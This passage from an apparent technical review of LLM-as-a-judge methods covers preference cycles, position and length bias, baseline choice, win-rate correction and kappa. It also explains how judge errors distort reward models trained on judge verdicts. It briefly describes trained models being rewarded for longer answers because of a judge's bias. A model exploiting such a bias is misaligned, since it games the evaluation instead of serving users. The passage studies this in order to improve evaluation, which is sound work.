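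Xu and colleagues suggest that when strong position bias left GPT-3.5-Turbo's averages close to 50%, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided which text came out slightly ahead. Such a preference puts all the texts in one ranking and can't produce a cycle, so the model's low cycle rate is not evidence of good judgment.

Counting violations also treats a near miss and a complete reversal alike. Xu and colleagues therefore add a graded measure based on the Bradley–Terry model. If $s_{AB}$ is the log-odds that the judge prefers A to B, the model predicts

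$$s_{AC} = s_{AB} + s_{BC}.$$

A judge that prefers A to B and B to C with probability 75% each should prefer A to C with probability 90%. If it prefers A to C with a probability of only 60%, its preferences don't form a cycle, but the probabilities don't fit one set of scores. The measure predicts each of the three probabilities from the other two, then averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between distributions that is zero when they match) between the predicted and observed probabilities. For GPT-4-Turbo, this average rose from 0.112 in the group with wide gaps to 0.143 in the group with none. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 throughout.

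Part of GPT-3.5-Turbo's higher score may come from position bias, because the measure compares prediction with observation in each order before averaging over the two orders. Suppose a judge has no view on quality and gives 80% to whichever text comes first. If A comes before B, B before C and A before C, the model predicts 94% for A over C, but the judge gives 80%.

Position bias was also closely linked to violations. For each instruction, Xu and colleagues summed how much GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities shifted when the two answers in each of the three pairs swapped places. Violations became more common as this total grew. In the group with three close models, all but one violation involved an order flip.

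This doesn't prove that position bias caused the violations. Order flips and cycles from ordinary noise are both most common when texts are close in quality, so instructions without flips would have fewer cycles even if position bias played no part. The single violation without a flip was a true cycle, and Xu and colleagues take such cases as evidence that a judge can apply different criteria to different pairs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Violations without flips were more common under some other prompts. When the judge had a checklist, reasoned first and could call ties, ten of 181 instructions without flips had a violation. Adding only the checklist barely changed the total number of violations, which was 64 with it and 68 without it.

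### Rates for other judges

Newer judges also produce few true cycles when they are shown each pair in both orders. Brocai and Becker had six small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, compare school texts and student essays, and recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave conflicting verdicts. The cycle rate was 0.0% for all six models on both sets of texts. Almost all of the remaining violations were chains of ties, which can be sensible.

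The rate of those violations added little information beyond the flip rate, with which it had a correlation of 0.93. Gemma-3-4B, which flipped on 78% of the school texts, had such violations in 27% of triples from those texts, compared with 8% for the larger Gemma-3-12B. A low cycle rate after combining verdicts from both orders can therefore mean that the judge is consistent or that its conflicts have become ties.

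*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports higher rates for judges of long answers to questions from Reddit, Stack Exchange and other sites. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 15.3%. Each verdict was the majority of three runs at temperature zero. Jahan and colleagues don't mention combining verdicts from both answer orders in this test, so position bias may have contributed to the violations.

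It is unclear what baseline these rates should be compared with. Jahan and colleagues illustrate their test with a case they call not testable: B beats both A and C, so either verdict on A and C fits a ranking. If they left such cases out of the total, coin flips would produce a violation in 50% of the rest. For a judge with a clear ranking, this would exclude about two-thirds of triples, because a triple is testable only if B is the middle text. In that case, cycles make up roughly 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples for the three judges.

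### Noise or more than one standard

Repeating the comparisons can show whether a cycle comes from noise. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, with scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0, one verdict per pair produces a cycle about 11% of the time. With the majority of 11 verdicts per pair, the rate falls to about 0.1%, because the majority nearly always favours the text with the higher score. (If the texts are equally good, it stays at 25% however many votes there are.)

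More votes have the opposite effect when a judge switches between criteria. Suppose it has three, each of which gives a valid ranking.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and completeness, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and completeness. A majority vote among the criteria therefore produces a cycle, although no single criterion does. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

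If the judge picks one criterion at random for each comparison, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability two-thirds. Collecting one verdict per pair then produces a cycle 33% of the time, and taking the majority of 11 verdicts per pair produces one 68% of the time. If the judge instead picked one criterion at random for each run, no run would contain a cycle, but the ranking would change from run to run.

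For this reason, Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring cycles within a run as well as agreement between rankings from different runs. They had three models compare people who needed homelessness services or emergency care. Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable across runs.

The cycle rate stayed about the same as more people were compared, whereas it fell in the Bradley–Terry simulations. This is weak evidence against the model, because the simulated rate would fall if each added person widened the range of scores, so that more pairs had wide gaps. Drawing more people from the same population doesn't widen the range much, and under the model the rate would then stay steady too.

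### A test of the single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested directly whether noise around one ranking could explain models' inconsistent choices. Their test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that a model chooses $i$ over $j$, and both $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are at least one half, then

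$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}).$$

Suppose a language model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. It should then prefer A to C at least 80% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts 90%. If it prefers A to C only 60% of the time, its majority verdicts still fit a ranking, but that probability is 20 percentage points below the minimum. The same minimum holds for every statistical model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is.

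Seven open-weight models compared pairs of items in four tasks, each with 50 items. They chose the funnier joke, the person a driverless car should sacrifice, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Every pair appeared many times, under four prompts and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

Estimated probabilities sometimes break the rule by chance, so Chawla and colleagues worked out how often to expect this. They ordered the items by average win rate and fitted a curve that gives the chance of winning from the difference between two items' averages. The curve could have any shape as long as a larger difference never made winning less likely. They then simulated 1,000 sets of verdicts from the curve and compared the average shortfall in the simulations with that in the real data.

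The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The extra shortfall remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each prompt and order separately, so neither a change of prompt nor simple position bias explains it.

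The excess varied greatly. For OLMo 3 7B on the dilemmas, the average shortfall was about nine percentage points greater than in the simulations. For Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, the excess was only 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter.

A model with one ranking can fail the test if its noise is uneven, so failing doesn't prove that a model has several rankings. Suppose a model's estimates of the populations of cities B and C are precise, but its estimate of A's is vague. Let the average scores be 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, with normally distributed noise six times as large for A as for the others. If the model puts B over C 92% of the time, it would put A over C only 74% of the time, which breaks the rule. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated between comparisons.

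### Fitting several rankings

Their proposed explanation is a mixture of rankings. The model has up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores, and each comparison uses set $k$ with probability $\pi_k$:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1 - \alpha_k}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})}} \right]$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the share of comparisons that are effectively random, and $\theta_{ik}$ is item $i$'s score in set $k$. Chawla and colleagues calculate an effective number of rankings that takes the weights into account. For human answers to the dilemmas, the weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives 2.6 effective rankings. The ranking with the largest weight gave priority to children and pregnant women, and the next gave priority to doctors and executives. Those rankings came from many people, whereas a model's rankings come from one set of parameters.

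Most of the 28 combinations of model and task produced more than one effective ranking, up to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the dilemmas. About a third produced one or very nearly one. Gemma 4 31B, for example, had a single ranking for the dilemmas but still failed the test of strong stochastic transitivity there. A mixture of rankings can't explain such failures, so something else, such as uneven noise, must contribute.

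On factual questions, the extra rankings looked more like confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Triples that included Denver broke the rule 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples.

A mixture of rankings always fits the same data at least as well as a single ranking, so Chawla and colleagues also held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. Its gains were largest on dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities.

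That weakens the case for applying the result to model judges. Of the four tasks, ranking jokes was the closest to judging texts. Five of the seven models appeared to have more than one ranking of the jokes, but the extra rankings hardly improved the predictions. None of the tasks involved comparing two answers to the same question, where accuracy, clarity and completeness might conflict. Repeating this test on such answers would show whether judges switch between criteria or are just noisy.

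### Averages that hide bad cases

Cycles can be rare overall but common on particular documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles from SummEval, three times per pair. The eight summaries of each article form 56 triples. The table gives the results for coherence.

| Judge | Triples with a cycle, on average | Articles with at least one cycle | Triples with a cycle, worst article |
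|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

Across all four criteria in the study, between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the low averages conceal widespread inconsistency. For Llama, though, the difference between the low average and the high share of articles is mostly due to the number of chances for a cycle in each article. With 56 chances per article, a rate of 0.8% would put at least one cycle in about 36% of articles even if cycles occurred completely at random.

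Mistral's cycles were much more concentrated. They appeared in 50% of the articles, but would have appeared in about 90% if they had been spread at random. On its worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles, while coin flips would produce 14 on average, so its ranking of those summaries was probably worthless. Some clustering is normal because one odd verdict can create several cycles, but many verdicts must conflict to produce a count that high. Gupta and Kumar suggest passing such articles to people.

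Llama had the most affected articles on fluency, at 66.7%. Nearly all the summaries in SummEval are fluent, so they differ little on this measure, and noise in judging such close pairs is likely to produce cycles. Position bias may have added to the cycles, since three runs per pair can't be split evenly between the two orders.

Gupta and Kumar also reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, then compared the resulting ranking of the eight summarising systems with the human one. Compared with ranking the systems by number of wins, this repair raised agreement on coherence, measured by Kendall's tau, from 0.57 to 0.64 for Llama, lowered it from 0.71 to 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini and left it unchanged for the other two models. Each change is equivalent to one pair of systems swapping places, so a ranking of eight systems is too short to show a small benefit. For Mistral, tau was 0.07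 with or without the repair, so its ranking was almost unrelated to the human one even after every cycle was removed.

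## Turning verdicts into rankings and testing them against people

A leaderboard ranks models on hundreds of prompts each, so one odd verdict or cycle has little effect on the ranking. The ranking depends more on which models are compared with each other and whether the judge's errors favour some models over others. Detecting that bias requires human labels or another trusted standard.

### One baseline for every model

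AlpacaEval compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. A model's score is its win rate, which is the judge's average preference for its answers over the baseline's. Ranking 20 models this way takes about 20 sets of comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes 190.

A ranking based on one baseline is less reliable if results against that baseline don't predict results against another. Xu and colleagues tested this on 20 models that also appear in Chatbot Arena, the public ranking based on human votes. GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair, and each model served once as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only four models (20%) held the same rank in all of them. Between any two rankings, an average of 61% of the models kept their rank.

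Keeping the same rank all 20 times is a strict test, since two close models both fail if they swap places once. Some swaps could be due to chance, because a win rate from 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points.

In one discrepancy, GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 0.50 means equal scores, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 0.72. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o therefore tie when compared directly, but GPT-4-Turbo is four percentage points ahead when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

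Xu and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the judge's non-transitive preferences, but a judge with a valid ranking for every prompt could also produce it. Suppose the judge ranks the models' answers A, B, C from best to worst on half the prompts, and B, C, A on the other half. A and B each win half their direct comparisons. Against C, though, A wins 50% and B wins 100%, because the models have different strengths and a single baseline shows only some of them.

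Cycles among whole models are rare. Xu and colleagues found none when they averaged their usual four calls per comparison. When they kept only one of the four at random, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

### Choosing the baseline

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that the strongest and weakest models make the worst baselines. Five open-weight judges compared every pair among 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, giving about 866,000 verdicts in total. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking that used Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength model, as the baseline had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the ranking based on all pairs. With o3, the strongest model, as the baseline, tau was 0.818.

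On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts can't show which of the other models is better. On average, two models received different verdicts on 45% of prompts when each was compared with o3, and on 61% when each was compared with o3 Mini.

The choice of baseline affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose two models receive different verdicts on some prompts, and one model does better on 55% of those. An evaluator needs 617 such prompts to detect that lead with 80% probability. This takes about 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and about 1,372 with o3, so 750 prompts are too few with either. If the model does better on 60% instead, the totals fall to 251 with o3 Mini and 341 with o3.

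Agreement with the human ranking, measured in tau, differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. The comparison is a little uneven, because they tried 22 baselines and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options.

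They recommend avoiding a fixed baseline where possible. For example, comparing all pairs among three models takes no more comparisons than comparing each with a fourth model. For a larger ranking, they suggest using a mid-strength model as the baseline, and a pilot on ten prompts was enough to identify the worst baselines. Mid-strength is relative to the models being ranked, so the baseline has to change as those models improve.

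### Round-robins

In a round-robin, every model is compared with every other, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single baseline. Xu and colleagues ran one with their 20 models and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results, counting a 70% preference as 0.7 of a win. The table compares AlpacaEval and the round-robin with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Length control statistically adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. The last column is calculated from Kendall's tau.

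| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval with length control | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin with length control | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

Adding opponents through a round-robin put four or five more pairs in the right order, while removing a known bias through length control did so for 17 or 18 more. Part of the benefit of length control may reflect the choice of human ranking, since Xu and colleagues used a version of Chatbot Arena that also adjusts for style.

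They also propose a scheme that needs fewer pairings, modelled on the Swiss system in chess, in which players face others with similar scores. A new model is first paired with a random model from the ranking. The software then refits the scores, pairs the new model with the remaining model whose score is closest, and repeats. Adding a model to a ranking of 20 takes five pairings instead of 20, and building a 20-model ranking from scratch takes 65 instead of 190. Agreement with the human ranking was nearly the same as for the full round-robin.

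More pairings can't fix errors the judge makes every time. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, even the rankings from complete round-robins had a tau of only 0.33 to 0.51 with the human ranking. At 0.51, the judge and the human voters put about a quarter of the pairs in opposite orders. The models and prompts differ from those of Xu and colleagues, so the lower figures don't show that judges have become worse.

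### Good rankings from bad verdicts

A judge can rank models correctly while getting many individual verdicts wrong. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 480 of 800 prompts and model B on the other 320, and the judge is right 65% of the time whichever model is better. On average, it gives A 312 correct wins and 112 mistaken ones, for a total of 424 out of 800. A finishes ahead about 96% of the time, even though the judge gets about 280 verdicts wrong.

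The same judge would be a poor choice for deciding which of two answers to show a user. Each verdict would be used on its own, so the judge's errors would not average out, and 35% of users would get the worse answer.

A judge's errors cancel out in the ranking only if they don't depend on which model wrote the answer. If the judge tends to pick longer answers and one model writes longer answers than the other, using more prompts makes a wrong result more certain.

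### Correcting a win rate

Even evenly spread errors shrink a lead. In the example above, A's true win rate was 60%, but the judge reported 53%. An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can undo the shrinkage. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Let $p$ be the observed win rate of A, $q_1$ the judge's accuracy when A is better, and $q_0$ its accuracy when B is better. The corrected win rate is

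$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If the judge is 80% accurate both when A should win and when B should win, and it reports a 56% win rate for A, the corrected win rate is $(0.56 + 0.80 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.80 - 1) = 0.36/0.60$, or 60%. In 100 pairs of which A should win 60, the judge would correctly give A 48 wins (80% of 60) and wrongly give it 8 more (20% of 40), for a total of 56, which matches the reported rate.

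The accuracies have to come from a calibration set, a sample of pairs that people have labelled. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction multiplies any error in the observed win rate by 1/J, so a one-point error becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and ten points when J is 0.1.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares this formula with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

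$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is A's win rate according to people on the labelled pairs, and the two $p$ terms are A's win rates according to the judge on all pairs and on the labelled pairs. The weight $\lambda$ is larger for a better judge. Suppose people prefer A in 58% of 200 labelled pairs. The judge prefers A in 54% of those pairs but in 56% of all pairs, so the labelled sample probably favours A slightly less than the full set does. With $\lambda = 0.58$, which suits a judge with 80% accuracy, the estimate rises to 59.2%.

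For that judge and 200 random labels, the margin of error with PPI++ is about 5.5 points, however many pairs the judge assesses. The margin is 6.8 points with the human labels alone and about 9 with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The Rogan–Gladen formula therefore does not help an evaluator who collects new labels for every comparison. Its advantage is that the same two accuracies can be reused for many models without further labelling.

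### When the judge's errors differ between models

Reusing the accuracies is safe only if the judge is equally accurate on every model's answers. Suppose models X and Y each truly beat a baseline half the time. On X's comparisons, the judge is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is better. Y writes confidently, so the judge is right 90% of the time when Y is better but only 60% when the baseline is. The judge therefore reports a win rate of 50% for X and 65% for Y. Correcting Y's rate with the accuracies from X gives (0.65 − 0.20)/0.60, or 75%, which widens Y's false lead from 15 points to 25. Correcting it with Y's own accuracies would give the true rate of 50%.

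Fiedler found a case like this in real data. Mistral Large marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. It marked each answer right or wrong rather than choosing between answers, but the same algebra applies to win rates. The table shows Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
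| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared accuracies | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate accuracies | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a deficit of 33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting with a separate accuracy for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53, which is too wide to show which model was ahead. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

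Mathematics is more worrying in one respect, because the shared correction produced a confident wrong answer even though the difference in J between the two models was not statistically significant. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's accuracies separately for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

### Making a few labels go further

The judge's scores can also carry information about how likely a win is. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, published in March, has a cheap judge score every answer and a trusted judge label a small sample. The sample shows how often a given lead in the cheap scores corresponds to a real win. If $z$ is the lead, the chance of winning is

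$$m(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta z}},$$

and the average of $m(z)$ over all prompts is the estimated win rate. In a public dataset with scores from 0 to 1, Sood estimated $\beta$ at 4.26, so a lead of 0.1 means a 60% chance of winning.

The cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61% of the labelled answers a score of exactly 0.85. When two answers had different scores, the higher-scoring one was better 73.6% of the time, though most of those pairs apparently compared answers to different prompts. For answers to the same prompt, the figure was 84.6%, based on only 26 pairs after Sood excluded 23 with tied scores. In 18 of the 26, one answer came from a model instructed to be unhelpful, and the judge got all 18 right. It got four of the other eight right, no better than chance.

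The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people. Calibrating a cheap judge to an expensive one's labels brings its judgments closer to the expensive judge's, including any biases in them.

DIAL (Cai et al., September 2026) does use human labels. It removes each judge's bias towards an answer's position, then combines all the judges' verdicts into a consensus score for each model. Its simplest version assumes that human scores equal the consensus scores multiplied by a constant. With 20 models, it then has to estimate only one number from the human labels instead of 19.

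Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the ranking in this version comes entirely from the judges, and the human labels determine only how far apart the models are. An adaptive version fits the human and judge data together, so the labels can change the consensus scores too. It sets the weight of the judge data by estimating how well each candidate weight would predict human comparisons left out of the fit.

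On Chatbot Arena data with 20 models, human labels alone gave finite scores in every trial only with 800 or more labels. A model that wins all its comparisons, for instance, has no finite Bradley–Terry score. DIAL produced rankings close to the human ranking with far fewer labels, but from 800 labels on, its advantage over human labels alone was modest. A simpler method of combining the same data beat human labels alone by 0.017 to 0.056 in Kendall's tau and stayed within 0.013 of adaptive DIAL.

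The judges' consensus becomes less useful as human labels accumulate. With $n$ labels, noise adds about $19/(2n)$ to prediction error (measured as log loss) when the scores of 20 models are estimated from human labels alone, and $1/(2n)$ when only the multiple is estimated from them. The second approach also has a fixed error if people and the consensus disagree. If that error is 0.01, human labels alone become the better choice after about 900 labels. The adaptive version is meant to handle this. When Cai and colleagues limited the judges to 2,000 verdicts, it kept improving with more human labels, while the simple version barely changed.

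### Agreement beyond chance

The usual way to test a judge against people is to count how often they agree. Norman and colleagues argue that this makes judges look better than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. Their June 2026 study covered 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 verdicts. They ran the judges at temperature zero and switched off or limited built-in reasoning. The table shows six of the judges. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance.

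| Judge | MT-Bench: agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: kappa | JudgeBench: order flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.435 | 0.653 | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 0.372 | 19.6% |

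Across all 21 judges, agreement on MT-Bench was 79% to 85%, while kappa was 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain all of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. If chance agreement among three labels is one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, not 0.51. The 85% figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. On the same assumption about chance, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all pairs, so ties probably account for much of the gap.

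The choice of test matters more than the correction. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The top ten judges on MT-Bench scored within 0.07 of one another, so ranks there are partly luck. On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A judge that matches people's tastes may still miss errors in mathematics or code.

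The two best judges rarely changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, a much better result than Sage found for the models of 2025. Prompts and material also affect how often a judge flips. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 12% of MT-Bench pairs in this study, compared with 91% of the news summaries in *BayesJudge*. Repeatability was again a poor guide to quality. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, but it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench.

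Kappa can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose people flag five of 100 cases as violations and a judge flags five different ones. They agree on 90 cases, but kappa is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that some kappas in its tests of coding agents were near or below zero because some violations were very rare. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, one dataset had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

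The problem can be extreme in pairwise tests. The standard loading software for RewardBench puts the better answer first every time, so the correct label is always "A" and kappa is zero for every judge, however accurate. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.90.

### How far people agree with each other

People don't agree almost perfectly with one another, which makes a kappa of 0.5 less disappointing. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), experts and a model judge compared machine-written literature surveys. The average kappa was 0.65 between the judge and an expert and 0.70 between two experts, so the judge agreed with the experts nearly as much as they agreed with one another.

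Feng and colleagues argue that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard. Their graduate students had a flip rate of 0.332 on Sage's hard set, higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro's, but that rate includes disagreement between people, because different students judged the two orders of each pair. If 79% of readers prefer one answer and none ever changes their mind, two random readers still disagree 33% of the time.

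The hard-set rate implies 67% agreement between students, close to the 66% and 63% that Feng and colleagues cite from two earlier datasets. Ordinary differences of opinion could therefore account for most of the hard-set rate. To compare the students fairly with Gemini, one would show both orders to the same student, some weeks apart, or give each order to a different model.

A judge can also agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In the 79–21 example, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random reader 79% of the time, while two random readers match each other only 67% of the time. The judge's rate is higher because it never picks the minority's favourite, not because its choices are better than those of the readers in the majority.

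Disagreement among readers also affects what a corrected win rate means. Suppose 70% of readers prefer the more popular answer in every pair, and A's answer is the more popular one in 60% of pairs. A then receives 54% of all votes. If the calibration set has one vote per pair, the corrected win rate estimates this 54% share of votes. Estimating the 60% share of pairs in which most readers prefer A requires several votes on each labelled pair.

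## Using verdicts to train models

Errors in verdicts do more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because the trained model learns to produce whatever the judge favours. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes two early steps towards training on model verdicts. In Constitutional AI, a model compared two answers under a written list of principles, and its choices replaced human labels about harmlessness. Lee and colleagues then found that labels from an off-the-shelf model worked about as well as human ones for summaries and helpful and harmless dialogue. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among the models whose training now involves pairwise judging.

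### Two ways to use a verdict

The verdicts can become labels. For each prompt $x$, the developer records a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, then trains a reward model that gives every answer a score $r$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model is a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network supplies the scores. If the answer labelled as the winner scores 2 points higher than the other, its predicted chance of winning is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the loss by moving the scores towards agreement with the label. The developer then trains a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

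Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, give its loss, which has the same form but replaces each answer's score with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability before preference training, and $\beta$ is a constant. An answer's score therefore measures how much more likely the model has become to write it. Wrong labels affect DPO and reward models through the same formula.

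The judge can also supply the reward during reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge compares them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets each answer's reward to the share of the other answers it beats. A training method called GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Eight answers form 28 pairs, but scoring them one at a time takes only eight calls. Training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with individual scores.

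### What errors do to the learned scores

Suppose A is preferred to B 90% of the time, and 15% of the labels flip at random. The labels then favour A with probability 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 78%. Even with unlimited labels, the reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 instead of the true ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs.

| True preference | Preference in the labels | True score gap | Learned score gap |
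|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 78.0% | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| 99% | 84.3% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

Wide gaps shrink most, because no measured preference can exceed 85%. The better text still comes out ahead in every row, and a developer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage with the Rogan–Gladen formula: (0.78 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.90. GRPO is less sensitive to shrinkage because it rescales the rewards. But if each pair in a group gets only one verdict, there are few other verdicts to offset a wrong one.

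Systematic bias is worse than random error. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer is longer. Between two equally good answers, the longer one wins 73% of the time, and a reward model trained on these verdicts learns to score it one point higher. More labels make the reward model reproduce this bias more precisely, and the language model then gets a higher reward for writing longer answers.

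Position bias can act more like noise when answers are shown in random order, because a reward model scores each answer without information about its position. Suppose two answers differ in quality by 0.5 in log-odds, and the judge leans towards the first slot by 1. The judge then picks the better answer 60% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.40. If the judge instead leans towards the second slot by 4.7, as estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries, the learned gap is only 0.02. The bias doesn't cancel if the order isn't random, so a developer who always puts a new model's answers in the favoured slot will train the reward model to give that model's style higher scores.

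Cycles, by contrast, can make the judge's preferences disappear from the trained model. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each text wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so it wins half overall. The loss is lowest when each text's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the model gives all three texts the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if they were equally good.

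Cycles are also a problem when the judge supplies the reward. If the judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each answer has one win and one loss. All three then get the same reward, so that prompt gives GRPO no training signal.

These calculations show harm to the scores. Whether the trained model gets noticeably worse is a separate question, which needs experiments.

### Why training pairs are hard to judge

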